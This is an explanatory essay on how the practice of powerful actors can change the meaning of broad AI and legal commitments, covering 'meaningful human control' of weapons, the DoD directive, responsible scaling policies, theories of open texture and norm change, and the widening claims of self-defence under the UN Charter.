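# How the practice of powerful actors changes the meaning of broad AI principles

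## What is interpretive drift, and why are broad commitments open to it?

Interpretive drift is a gradual change in what people take a commitment to require while its words stay the same. Governments, armed forces and companies have worded many of their AI commitments in general terms, which leaves much room for drift. Three of the best-known phrases are "meaningful human control", "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "responsible scaling".

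"Meaningful human control" began as a campaign group's demand. In a 2011 doctrine note, officials at the British Ministry of Defence wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, took a stricter line, telling the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The next month, the British NGO Article 36 compared the two statements in *Killer Robots* (2013), which called on the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It set three minimum conditions: the operator must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects; a person must take a positive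 action to start the attack; and the people who assess and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2016) later said it had coined the phrase, which it called "a form of words". In September 2025, 42 states advocated meaningful human control in a joint statement to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, according to a 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion forum.

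The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department first issued the directive in November 2012, and it binds only the Department's own offices and services.

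"Responsible scaling" is a company's promise to the public. "Scaling" here means making AI models more capable, chiefly by training them with more computing power. The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from ARC Evals, now called METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked developers to state what level of capability they could handle safely with their present safeguards, and at what point they would stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published such a policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) made a "public commitment" to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prompted by the British government's interest in such policies, the company described itself as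 "unilaterally adopting" the policy, which no one had required and no other party had signed.

### Open texture, rules and standards

Friedrich Waismann's notion of open texture, introduced in 1945, explains why general words behave this way. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a word has open texture if a case could arise where neither the word's established use nor the facts settle whether it applies. In Waismann's example, a substance passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. People had never decided whether such a substance would count as gold, because they had never needed to.

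Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can fix that, at least for a given purpose, by agreeing on a height. They can't fix open texture this way because they don't know where the next gap in a word's meaning will appear. Shapiro and Roberts quote an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn in which technology opened such a gap. The meaning of "mother" was clear enough until one woman could provide the egg, a second carry the child and a third raise the child.

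The meaning of "human control" of a weapon has become unclear in much the same way. When one soldier picked out the target, aimed and fired, nobody had to say which of those acts counted as control. Once a person can set a search area and a type of target and leave the rest to the weapon, one person no longer has to do all three, and nobody can tell from the older use of the phrase which of them a human must still do.

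The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law with an invented rule that no one may take a vehicle into the park. A motor car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether a bicycle, a pair of roller skates or a toy electric car is one. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that no drafter can remove such doubts in advance, because drafters cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not fully decided what they want. The people who wrote the park rule had chosen quiet over the convenience of motorists, but they had not weighed quiet against children's pleasure in toy cars, since the question had never come up. Whoever first has to answer that question must choose between the two, and the choice makes the rule's aim more definite.

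That last step makes drift possible. If each application of a general word to a new case adds a little to its meaning, the people who apply it most often determine much of what it comes to mean.

Hart thought that even very general words have clear cases. Article 36 (2014) gave one for meaningful human control. A person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else, is in the loop but does not meaningfully control the weapon. Someone who proposes such a system cannot defend it on the grounds that the phrase is broad.

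How much of a commitment's meaning is left to settle later depends on its form. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act ("no more than 30 minutes"), while a standard ("a reasonable time") leaves that to be judged afterwards. Rules have open texture too, as the park example shows, but only in borderline cases. Many real documents mix the two. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a rule that models be tested after every fourfold increase in a measure of the computing power behind them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summed up the original promise as a standard, requiring safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels".

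### Drift, revision and breach

Interpretive drift is a change in what a commitment is taken to mean while its wording stays the same. For example, a hypothetical hospital uses software to read scans, and its published policy says only that a doctor will give every AI diagnosis appropriate review before it reaches the patient. In the first year, a doctor spends about ten minutes on each one, opening the scan, reading the patient's history and forming a view before looking at the software's answer. Then the caseload grows, the software is seldom wrong, and the review shrinks to five minutes and then to one. After three years, the doctor looks at the answer for ten seconds and clicks to confirm. Managers plan shifts around that pace, new doctors learn it as normal, and they would all call the review appropriate.

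The hospital could have reached the same result by revision, which means changing the words of a commitment, whether or not the change is announced. Management might have replaced "every AI diagnosis" with "a sample of AI diagnoses". Companies often revise their AI policies, and Anthropic's scaling policy had reached version 3.0 by February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

A breach is conduct that violates what people still think the commitment requires. Everyone at the hospital may still think that appropriate review takes several minutes. If one tired doctor then clicks through forty scans in a row, that doctor has broken the policy but hasn't changed its meaning.

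Revision, breach and drift leave different traces. A revision leaves two texts, which anyone who kept the old one can compare. A breach leaves a gap between what someone did and what everyone agrees they should have done, which an inspector can report. Drift leaves neither, because the text is the same and the conduct matches what people now believe it requires. Breach can also turn into drift. If the tired doctor's habit spreads and no one objects, conduct that counted as a breach in the first year fits the accepted reading by the third.

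A commitment has become hollow when it stays in force but constrains less than it did, whether through drift or revision. Drift does not always make a commitment hollow, since a reading can also change for good reasons or become stricter.

### Why drafters choose broad words

Drafters often choose broad wording deliberately, and they have had respectable reasons for it. One is that it lets people who disagree support the same commitment. METR wrote that "different parties might mean different things" by responsible scaling. It intended the policies to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. Both camps could accept a promise to stop if tests found danger, because each could expect the tests to support its view.

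Something similar happened with weapons. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), Crootof observed that any consensus among states, supporters of a ban and sceptics rested on the broad idea of meaningful human control. That consensus was thin, and a critic of the phrase, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), described how widely its readings differ. For some, it means a human hand on the trigger. For others, an engineer who codes part of the targeting during development has already exercised a degree of control, and the weapon may then make its own decisions in battle.

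Drafters also write broadly because they do not know how the technology will develop. Anthropic compared its policy to "building the airplane while flying it". The company set out safeguards for its existing models and the next level of danger, but put off defining the higher levels, which would apply to systems no one had built. Anthropic (2023) called the commitments its "current best guess" when it announced the policy, and said course corrections would almost certainly be necessary.

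Drafters may also keep commitments broad to keep signatories, since a precise text gives each government a specific sentence to refuse. In *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, Liivoja (2025) compared seven sets of legally non-binding principles on military AI. About 60 states had endorsed the US-sponsored Political Declaration of 2023, and about as many had backed the declarations from two summits led by the Netherlands and South Korea. One of the summit texts includes the proposition that AI applications should be "ethical and human-centric", but Liivoja found no explanation in it of what that means.

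Broad commitments also have merits. Suppose that governments had agreed in 2013 on a rule that a person must approve every shot. Ships already carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, so navies would have had to give up a defence that few people objected to, or ignore the rule. Article 36 acknowledged these systems, and noted that the argument for their lawful use depended on how well the operator understood the sensors and controlled where and for how long the systems ran. Under a broader standard, people can ask whether that kind of control is good enough, and ask again when the guns change. Hart argued more generally that a drafter who fixes the meaning of a word settles later cases "in advance, but also in the dark". Crootof also saw benefits in an imprecise standard for a new technology, but wanted a minimum requirement so that no one could interpret "meaningful human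 control" in a way that weakens the existing protection of civilians.

An actor that prefers less constraint can use the same room for interpretation. Article 36 warned in 2013 that, unless someone defined meaningful control, automated weapons risked "a slippery slope towards less human control".

### Telling learning from hollowing out

A changed reading may be what the drafters hoped for or what they feared, and telling the two apart requires a test. A new reading reflects honest learning if it serves the commitment's stated purpose as well as the old one did and those who adopt it can justify it openly. If it serves that purpose less well, it weakens the commitment.

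The appeal to purpose comes from Hart's critic Lon Fuller. Schauer (2008) recounts the exchange in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Fuller imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a fully working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller claimed that nobody can tell whether the rule excludes it without asking what the rule is for. We can accept that purpose is the right thing to check when a reading changes without accepting his stronger view that words never settle anything by themselves.

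The hospital's review is meant to catch the software's mistakes before they hurt a patient. Suppose the staff recheck two thousand old cases and find that doctors catch as many mistakes in ten seconds with the suspicious area marked on the screen as they did in ten minutes without the marking. They publish the figures and keep the shorter review. This change is learning, even though the review is now sixty times shorter. But if the managers counted only scans per shift, and more mistakes now get through, the hospital is keeping its promise of review in name only.

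The test works only if someone wrote the purpose down beforehand, because otherwise the actor can restate it to fit whatever it now does. All three AI phrases have a recorded purpose, but the purposes differ in kind. The Department of Defense wants to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which one could in principle count. METR wants safeguards to stay ahead of dangerous capabilities, which is harder to measure but still a matter of fact. Article 36 holds that the law of war depends on humans exercising moral judgment in each attack. A weapon that made fewer mistakes with less human involvement might pass the test under the Department's purpose but fail it under Article 36's, and accuracy figures would not settle that dispute.

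Openness matters because outsiders seldom see the evidence. If an actor changes its reading of a commitment without giving reasons, it may have learned something, but outsiders have no grounds to believe so. METR allowed that a developer might keep scaling past its own limits if reckless rivals posed a great enough danger, but said the developer should then tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking this exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. In 2023, Anthropic committed to consult governments before any emergency loosening of its commitments, and to present the case for it publicly "to the extent possible".

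### What makes an actor powerful

In Hart's own examples of standards, someone other than the party under the duty has the final say on what the duty requires. A legislature may require "safe systems" of work and let an administrative body specify what that means for each industry. Or it may require reasonable care and leave people to judge for themselves what that means, "subject to correction by a court".

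For the purposes of drift, an actor is powerful when that correction is missing or weak. Such an actor builds or uses the systems in question, others depend on it, and no one can readily overrule its reading. The Department of Defense fits this description because it fields the weapons and its own Under Secretary for Policy issues the guidance on how to carry out the directive. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company's board decided on changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is also one of the company's governing bodies. A powerful actor's reading can also spread to other countries that depend on it. The contributor to The Cove wrote that Australia has not published its own standard for strikes that an AI system recommends, so its commanders in practice work to whichever standard a coalition partner has built into the targeting tool. By contrast, Article 36, which coined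 the term "meaningful human control", can only try to persuade the armies that interpret the term.

The hospital is in a weaker position than any of these armies or companies, because a patient harmed after a ten-second review could sue, and a judge would then decide what appropriate review had required.

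## How can practice change what a principle means when its words stay the same?

A judge could tell the hospital what appropriate review requires, but international courts can seldom correct a state this way because they generally need its consent to hear a case. International law therefore relies heavily on what the parties to a treaty do after they sign it. Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account later practice "which establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation".

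### Treaty practice, custom and silence

Voting in the UN Security Council is an example. The UN Charter requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members" for decisions of substance. On a plain reading, any one of the five could block a decision by abstaining. But the Council's members did not treat abstentions as vetoes, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted their reading in an advisory opinion on Namibia. The phrase is still in the Charter. The International Law Commission (2018), a UN body of legal experts, noted that the Court gave practice an important role in determining the treaty's meaning but did not say that practice had amended it.

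The Commission also drafted thirteen conclusions on when such practice counts. The UN General Assembly took note of them in its resolution *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), which includes the full text. The parties must have a common understanding that they are aware of and accept. They don't all have to act on it, since some may accept the others' practice by staying silent. Practice has more weight when it is clear, specific and repeated. One party's practice alone is weaker evidence. The conduct of companies and campaign groups is not treaty practice, though it can help in assessing what states do.

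Practice can widen or narrow the meaning of a treaty, but lawyers disagree about whether it can modify one. In the 1960s the International Law Commission proposed an article that would have allowed this. States at the Vienna conference deleted the article by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions, and the International Court of Justice has never explicitly found that practice modified a treaty. Instead, it has treated readings that were hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of the words as interpretation. A treaty's meaning can therefore change a lot while its words stay the same, and the more change courts accept as interpretation, the less reason anyone has to amend the text.

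Much then depends on whether other actors object, because silence can be treated as acceptance of another actor's claim, which is called acquiescence. In 1962, the Court had to decide whether the temple of Preah Vihear belonged to Cambodia or Thailand. The treaty set the boundary along a watershed, but a map drawn by French officials, who then governed Cambodia, put the temple on the Cambodian side, and Thailand had not objected. The Court held that the circumstances had called for a reaction within a reasonable period, and that a state which stayed silent "must be held to have acquiesced".

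According to the International Law Commission, courts do not readily find that a state has acquiesced in a practice. For silence to support a new rule of custom, the silent state must have known of the practice, or the practice must have been so public that one can assume it knew. The state must also have had the time and ability to respond, and a reason to, such as harm to its interests. So a government's silence about a targeting procedure it has never heard of does not count as acquiescence.

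Custom, the unwritten law that binds states generally, forms when a practice is widespread, representative and consistent, and states follow it because they believe the law requires or permits it. The International Law Commission illustrates the need for this belief with the red carpets that governments roll out for visiting heads of state. Governments do this out of courtesy, so even if all of them did it, none would be legally required to.

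It is harder to say which states have to take part. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, it matters whether the practice includes that of "specially affected States", the ones most involved in the activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. The commentary adds that the term does not refer to power. For a rule on foreign investment, these states would include both the countries that export capital and those that receive it. By the same reasoning, a rule on drones would have to take into account the practice of the states where the strikes land as well as the few that carry them out. But governments that own a new weapon can still claim that their practice should count for most. When the Commission debated its text in 2018, members disagreed about whether the concept of specially affected states was a problem.

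Breaking a rule does not necessarily weaken it. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by citing an exception within it, whether or not the exception applies. Such defences can still widen the exception, however. If ten governments in turn cite self-defence against ever more distant threats, each confirms that unprovoked force is illegal but also adds to the evidence that self-defence is broad.

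Governments can also leave a legal text unchanged but introduce new terms alongside it. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, criticises the phrase "bias mitigation", which is common in policies on military AI. Human rights law requires states to eliminate discrimination, but a government that talks only of mitigating bias may come to think reducing it is enough. Kgomosotho argues that legal obligations can legitimately change only through agreement between states or through custom, and that new terms which bypass both risk creating a parallel set of standards.

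These conditions apply to treaties and custom. The directive, the company policies and the summit declarations on AI are neither. No rule determines how many of the people who apply the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" have to agree before its meaning changes, or whose silence counts as agreement.

### How routine creates norms

Much of what armed forces do with new weapons would not meet the lawyers' conditions, yet it still changes what people expect. To explain this, Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, distinguishes the international legal order from the wider international normative order. The legal order consists of treaties, declarations, resolutions and established custom. The normative order includes all accepted interpretations of those rules, as well as shared ideas of appropriate conduct that may have no link to law and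 may never have been written down.

Bode argues that two kinds of practice shape the normative order. Actors reflect on deliberative practices and usually argue for them in public, as when a government justifies killing a terrorist suspect abroad as self-defence. Non-deliberative practices are operational and often hidden, such as how engineers design a weapon and crews use it. She treats this as an idealised distinction.

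Bode holds that norms concern both what people ought to do and what they normally do, and that normal practice can produce norms about what people ought to do. Suppose engineers design an air defence console that gives its operator ten seconds to approve a target. The army writes a manual around the console and uses it to train crews. The designers of the next model start from ten seconds because that seems to work, and an officer who wants two minutes now has to explain why. People accept ten seconds as enough for human control because it is familiar and efficient, though nobody has ever argued that it is enough. Bode calls this kind of appropriateness functional. Operators of such systems do sometimes have as little as ten seconds to decide, as she told Ruigrok (2026) in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*.

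What people accept as appropriate in this sense may be wrong. In the same interview, she pointed out that slavery was once a norm.

Practice can come before an agreed principle, although diplomats tend to picture states agreeing on a principle first and officials then writing procedures to carry it out. Armies used landmines for decades before governments negotiated a convention on them. In a companion article, *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (2023), Bode notes that weapons with autonomous functions already exist and have influenced states' ideas of human control, although people debating autonomous weapons treat them as a future problem.

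This account is weakest in explaining how a habit becomes a norm. Bode accepts that not every practice creates a norm. She thinks it matters how many actors follow a practice and who they are, but leaves it to research to establish which practices do create norms. Finding a ten-second console tells a researcher what crews do, but to show that a norm exists, the researcher also needs evidence that people treat ten seconds as enough, for instance by defending it or resisting a request for more time.

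The people who apply a norm are often not the ones who negotiated it. Wiener (2009), in *Enacting meaning-in-use*, explains why this matters. Meaning-in-use is what a norm means to particular people at a particular time. Wiener separates three aspects of a norm. A norm has formal validity if a text lays it down, and social recognition if people who deal with one another have come to understand it the same way. Cultural validation comes from each person's everyday experience.

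Wiener asks, for example, whether a treaty against torture allows exceptions in special circumstances. Diplomats who have worked together for years may all give the same answer, while an interrogator who has never met them gives another. She expects readings to differ when the people who set a norm and the people who follow it work in separate settings. This explains why several readings of the same words exist at once, but not why one of them prevails. Bode is more helpful on that question, because crews have to work with the reading built into their equipment.

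### How organisations redefine the rules they follow

Sociologists have studied similar changes inside organisations. In a 1977 article, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. A school needs certified teachers and an approved curriculum to count as a school, but its managers seldom check closely what happens in the classroom. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of formal structure from actual work "decoupling". It lasts only while nobody inspects the work closely, so managers have a reason to limit inspection and rely on everyone's good faith.

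Decoupling, where an organisation does less than it publicly promises, does not by itself mean that the meaning of a commitment has drifted. As long as people still think the commitment requires what was promised, the organisation is in breach, even if nobody outside notices. An AI company could decouple its work from its published safety policy, and outsiders would need more than the document to find out.

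Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, showed how the steps organizations take to display compliance with a law can come to be seen as what the law requires. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate but said little about what they had to do to comply. Employers responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another as protection against lawsuits, and in time people came to expect them of any law-abiding firm.

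Judges then began to treat the same structures as evidence of compliance. In 1998, the Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the remedies on offer. A complaints procedure helps an employer to show both. Edelman and her colleagues examined federal court opinions from several decades and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures without asking whether they worked. Unlike the courts in Hart's examples, which correct the party under a duty, these courts adopted employers' understanding of what their duty was.

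Diane Vaughan described a change that nobody intended and that did not depend on impressing outsiders. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and the designers had expected hot gas not to damage them. After a flight in 1981, engineers found damage. They analysed it, concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they repeated the analysis and accepted more risk. Vaughan called this "the normalisation of deviance". She found that people were largely following their procedures, whereas earlier accounts had blamed managers for knowingly breaking rules to keep to a schedule.

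She used the term "structural secrecy" to explain why no one outside the work group stopped them. The overall pattern could stay hidden without anyone concealing it, because specialists each knew only their own part, reports lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy, and safety regulators depended on the organisation for their information.

The engineers could conclude from each safe return only that the rings had not failed yet, although they had data and thought they were learning. A run of successes looks much the same whether the margin of safety is wide or nearly gone. The hospital's recheck of old cases, by contrast, could have shown that ten-second reviews missed more mistakes.

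### What each account predicts

These accounts differ on who leads a change of meaning, whether outsiders can see it and which way it goes.

| Account | Who leads | Can outsiders see it? | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty practice and custom | States that act on a reading, with the acceptance of others | Yes, since states cannot accept what they do not know about | Either way |
| Routine becomes norm (Bode) | States that design and use the technology | Public arguments, yes; operational routines, seldom | Towards what users find efficient |
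| Meaning-in-use (Wiener) | Whoever applies the norm in each setting | Only by studying how those people understand it | None; readings diverge |
| Decoupling (Meyer and Rowan) | Managers who need outside approval | The display, yes; the work behind it, no | The display becomes more elaborate while the work goes its own way |
| Compliance routines define the law (Edelman) | Regulated organisations and their advisers, followed by courts | The routines, yes; whether they work, often not | Towards procedures that organisations can easily run and point to |
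| Normalisation of deviance (Vaughan) | The people closest to the work | Rarely before an accident | Towards more accepted risk |

One case may fit several of these accounts, so evidence that counts against one of them is the most useful. If armies interpreted "human control" more strictly as they gained experience with a weapon, Vaughan's prediction would fail for that case. If one army loosened its interpretation and no other followed, Vaughan would explain the change better than Bode, because the norms Bode describes have to be shared. If governments argued for the change openly while others were free to protest, the lawyers' account would fit best.

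Accidents also skew the available evidence. Bode told Ruigrok that when air defence systems hit their own side, more people spoke up and more reports appeared on how the systems worked. Researchers therefore know most about the routines that went wrong. They may miss routines that changed without causing harm or that became stricter.

### If meaning is use, has anything drifted?

The claim that a term's meaning has drifted depends on comparing what it meant earlier with what it means now. A sceptic can object that a general term has no meaning apart from what people do with it. On this view, when armies change their consoles, the meaning of "control" changes too, and no older or truer meaning remains for it to have drifted from.

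Hurd (2016), in *The permissive power of the ban on war*, argues that practice can change what the UN Charter requires. Lawyers consult past practice to interpret the Charter, which would be pointless if practice could not affect the answer. Because the practice and wishes of the strongest states dominate legal interpretation, the rules shift towards those states' interests. Eventually, a powerful state complies with the ban on war by pursuing its security as it understands it, which Hurd calls "law that cannot be broken". If he is right, nobody can use the ban as an independent standard for judging such a state, because the state's own interests have helped to define compliance.

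Hurd doesn't think a state can make a war lawful merely by calling it defensive. Other governments and lawyers often contest the claim, and the Charter still forbids wars of aggression and wars for profit. Even so, *How Not to Do Things with International Law* (2018), a review of his book on international law, warns that he could unwittingly support the idea that law is only power politics in disguise.

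Bode takes Hurd to mean that searching for a shared core of legal understanding is futile because no objective standard of legality exists. She replies that scholars can still track what states jointly take a rule to require, without claiming to know what the law really means. States share a good deal of understanding in many areas of international law, but their agreement on the use of force has become patchier. She thinks this loss has consequences, since law restrains states more when they agree on when and how they may use force.

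This reply answers the general objection, and Hurd's own argument also depends on comparing an earlier reading of a rule with a later one. He writes that the scope of lawful self-defence has expanded since 1945, so that a threat can now justify force where the Charter required an armed attack. His argument makes it hard to accuse powerful states of departing from a rule's one true meaning. But drift is a change in what people think a commitment requires, and that can happen whether or not a true meaning exists.

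Ludwig Wittgenstein, who originated the idea that meaning is use, also insisted that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it. People who use a rule correct one another's mistakes, and researchers can study those corrections. In the hospital's first year, a colleague would have challenged a ten-second review, but by the third year nobody would. Complaints, training notes and incident reports could all show when the challenges stopped.

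The objection has more force where people never agreed in the first place. *Contestation 'all the way down'* (2016) describes a related difficulty: if the meaning of norms is inherently unstable, it is hard to see how norms can be shared understandings, as mainstream research takes them to be. The article argues that even Wiener, who starts from the observation that people contest norms, ends up treating norms as facts. "Meaningful human control" has had rival readings for most of the time it has been in use, so a researcher may find no shared original reading to compare later ones with. The researcher can still compare the range of readings that governments defended in one year with the range they defended ten years later, or follow one government's reading over time. Both methods require dated records of what each government said the phrase required, and of what it built and used.

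## Has the right of self-defence really expanded?

The UN Charter requires governments to report to the Security Council when they use force in self-defence, which creates a dated record of how they justify it. Since 1945, a few governments have used these reports and other statements to claim a wider right than the Charter's words suggest. Lawyers disagree about how far other states have accepted these claims.

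### The text and its conditions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another's territory or political independence. The Security Council can authorise exceptions. A state that has neither the Council's approval nor the consent of the country where the fighting takes place has to rely on Article 51, which preserves an "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". Collective self-defence means helping another state that is under attack. The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace, and a state that uses it must report to the Council immediately.

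Lawyers call these reports Article 51 letters. A letter cannot make an attack lawful, but it commits a government to a stated reason that others can dispute. In the 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice treated a missing report as a possible sign that a state did not believe its own claim of self-defence.

Customary law adds two conditions that Article 51 does not mention. Force must be necessary, so a state cannot use it if diplomacy or other peaceful means would remove the danger. It must also be proportionate to what self-defence requires. States that claim a right to strike first usually also accept that the attack they fear must be imminent.

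The classic wording of these conditions comes from the Caroline dispute. In 1837, British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and burned the Caroline, a boat that private American citizens were using to supply Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, answered that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its forces had done nothing excessive.

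Lawyers usually cite this formula as a strict limit, but US officials have also used the incident to support a broad right of self-defence. *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?* (Chachko and Deeks, 2016) quotes John Bellinger, a former State Department legal adviser. In 2007 he cited the Caroline as early authority for attacking armed groups in a country that will not or cannot stop them. He conceded that Webster may not have thought the facts justified the British raid.

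### Striking first, and adding up small attacks

Read literally, Article 51 allows a state to defend itself only once an attack occurs. The United States and several other governments hold that customary law also allows anticipatory self-defence, meaning force against an attack that is about to happen. The International Court of Justice expressed no view on this in the Nicaragua case, because neither side had raised it. Preventive self-defence, against a danger that may develop later, has had much less support.

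For a long time, even US lawyers resisted the preventive version of self-defence. Abram Chayes was the State Department's legal adviser during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the government chose not to justify its naval quarantine as self-defence. His reason, quoted in Brunnée and Toope's *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors* (2018), was that if a threatening deployment were enough to justify force, using it would become "essentially a question for unilateral decision", which nobody could review or even sensibly criticise.

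In 1981, Israel bombed the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq, and the United States joined a unanimous Security Council resolution condemning the attack. Brian Finucane's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Just Security, 2026) quotes the American position that there was no evidence Iraq was planning an attack, and that the "capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" did not by itself justify force. The George W. Bush administration later spoke of preventive self-defence, but its legal case for invading Iraq in 2003 rested on Iraq's breach of a Security Council ceasefire resolution.

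Governments have also argued that several small attacks can add up to one armed attack. The argument is reasonable, since the Court in Nicaragua reserved that term for the gravest uses of force, and if each attack were judged alone, a hostile neighbour could harass a country indefinitely without triggering Article 51. But force justified this way often looks like retaliation. When Britain bombed a fort at Harib in Yemen in 1964, it cited a series of raids on territory it protected. The Security Council condemned reprisals and deplored the bombing by nine votes to none, with Britain and the United States abstaining.

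The Court came closest to deciding the point in the 2003 Oil Platforms case. US forces had attacked Iranian platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit a US-flagged tanker and a mine damaged a US warship. The Court found that the United States had not proved Iran responsible, and that the incidents "even taken cumulatively" did not seem to amount to an armed attack. It therefore rejected the American claim of self-defence, although it dismissed Iran's claim for reparation on other grounds. By weighing the incidents together, the Court left open the possibility that a worse series would have amounted to an armed attack. William Taft, then the State Department's legal adviser, replied in a 2004 article that a proportionate response should take account of the whole series of attacks and of what would deter the next one. His successor used that passage to defend a much larger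 war in 2026.

### Armed groups and the "unwilling or unable" formula

The Charter's drafters were thinking of wars between states, though Article 51 does not say who must carry out the armed attack. In Nicaragua, the Court held that a state commits an armed attack through irregular forces if it sends them to carry out sufficiently grave violence. Supplying them with weapons and logistical support might be unlawful, but it was not an armed attack. A state attacked by rebels whom a neighbour had only armed could therefore take measures short of force against that neighbour, but could not invade it.

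Israel had already challenged this view in the 1970s, when it claimed a right to attack Palestinian groups in Lebanon because Lebanon was unwilling or unable to stop them. The Security Council denounced the attacks and many states rejected them, though Brunnée and Toope note that these objections had little to do with whether an armed group could trigger Article 51. The United States began to assert a broader right in the 1980s. In 1995, its State Department spokesman defended Turkish operations against Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, arguing that Iraq could not prevent attacks from there.

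After the attacks of 11 September 2001, two Security Council resolutions recognised the right of self-defence without naming any state as the attacker. Most governments supported the campaign in Afghanistan that followed. The American and British letters to the Council relied on the Taliban government's support for al-Qaeda, so their argument stayed close to the older requirement of a link to a state, although this is often taken as the moment when the law changed.

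The Court did not adopt the supposed change. In its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, it described Article 51 as covering an "armed attack by one State against another State". A year later, in Armed Activities, it rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence for its operations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because the rebel attacks Uganda complained of were not attributable to the Congo. It declined to decide whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces could trigger the right without a state's involvement, but two judges wrote separately that they could.

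States have moved further than the Court towards accepting that armed groups can commit armed attacks. Brunnée and Toope, who are sceptical of most claims of expansion, find this "much more widely accepted" than before 2001. Chatham House's *Attacks on 'drug boats' are pushing the US away from the consensus* (2025) treats it as settled when an attack is as destructive as one by regular forces, as the attack on the World Trade Center was.

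When an armed group attacks a state from another country, bombing the group means bombing that country, which may have done nothing worse than lose control of a border region. Under the "unwilling or unable" formula, the victim state may use force there if the local government will not or cannot stop the attacks.

In September 2014, the United States used the formula to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria without Syria's consent, partly in defence of Iraq. It argued in a letter that states "must be able to defend themselves" in such cases. Canada sent a similar letter in March 2015, and Australia sent one that September. Other coalition members were more cautious. Britain cited the collective self-defence of Iraq in its letter of November 2014, and France cited Article 51 in its letter of September 2015 without mentioning the formula. Bahrain, Jordan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United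 Arab Emirates took part in the operations but made no explicit legal claim. Syria, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela objected, while many states kept silent.

After Islamic State's attacks in Paris in November 2015, the Security Council called for "all necessary measures, in compliance with international law" in the territory the group held. Its resolution neither authorised force under the Charter nor endorsed any claim of self-defence. In a letter that December, Germany took a narrower position than the United States. It cited the resolution and argued that states could respond in the part of Syria where the government had lost effective control. Belgium took the same position in June 2016. On that view, a state that controlled its territory would not be exposed to bombing just because a group plotted attacks there.

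### Counting supporters

Chachko and Deeks tried to count how many states backed the formula. They surveyed states that had used force since 1945 against armed groups abroad without the local government's consent, and added some that had only stated a view. They classified each state by the closest it had ever come to endorsing the formula, so a state that had clearly endorsed it once counted as a supporter even if it criticised others for relying on it. Their updated list has ten explicit supporters: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey and Israel. It also has three implicit supporters (Belgium, Iran and South Africa), ten ambiguous entries and six objectors.

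Brunnée and Toope checked whether each state on an earlier version of the same list had held its position consistently. They removed Germany and Belgium, whose argument was narrower; the Czech Republic, whose government had said it was unsure whether the test was law; Russia, which had retreated from the test over Syria; and Canada, which had stopped its air strikes. That left the United States, Israel, Australia and Turkey as clear supporters. Britain was an ambiguous one, since its prime minister had used the phrase in public but the government had not used it in any of its letters to the Council. They placed the Non-Aligned Movement, a loose group of 120 states, on the other side. Its 2016 summit declared that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted".

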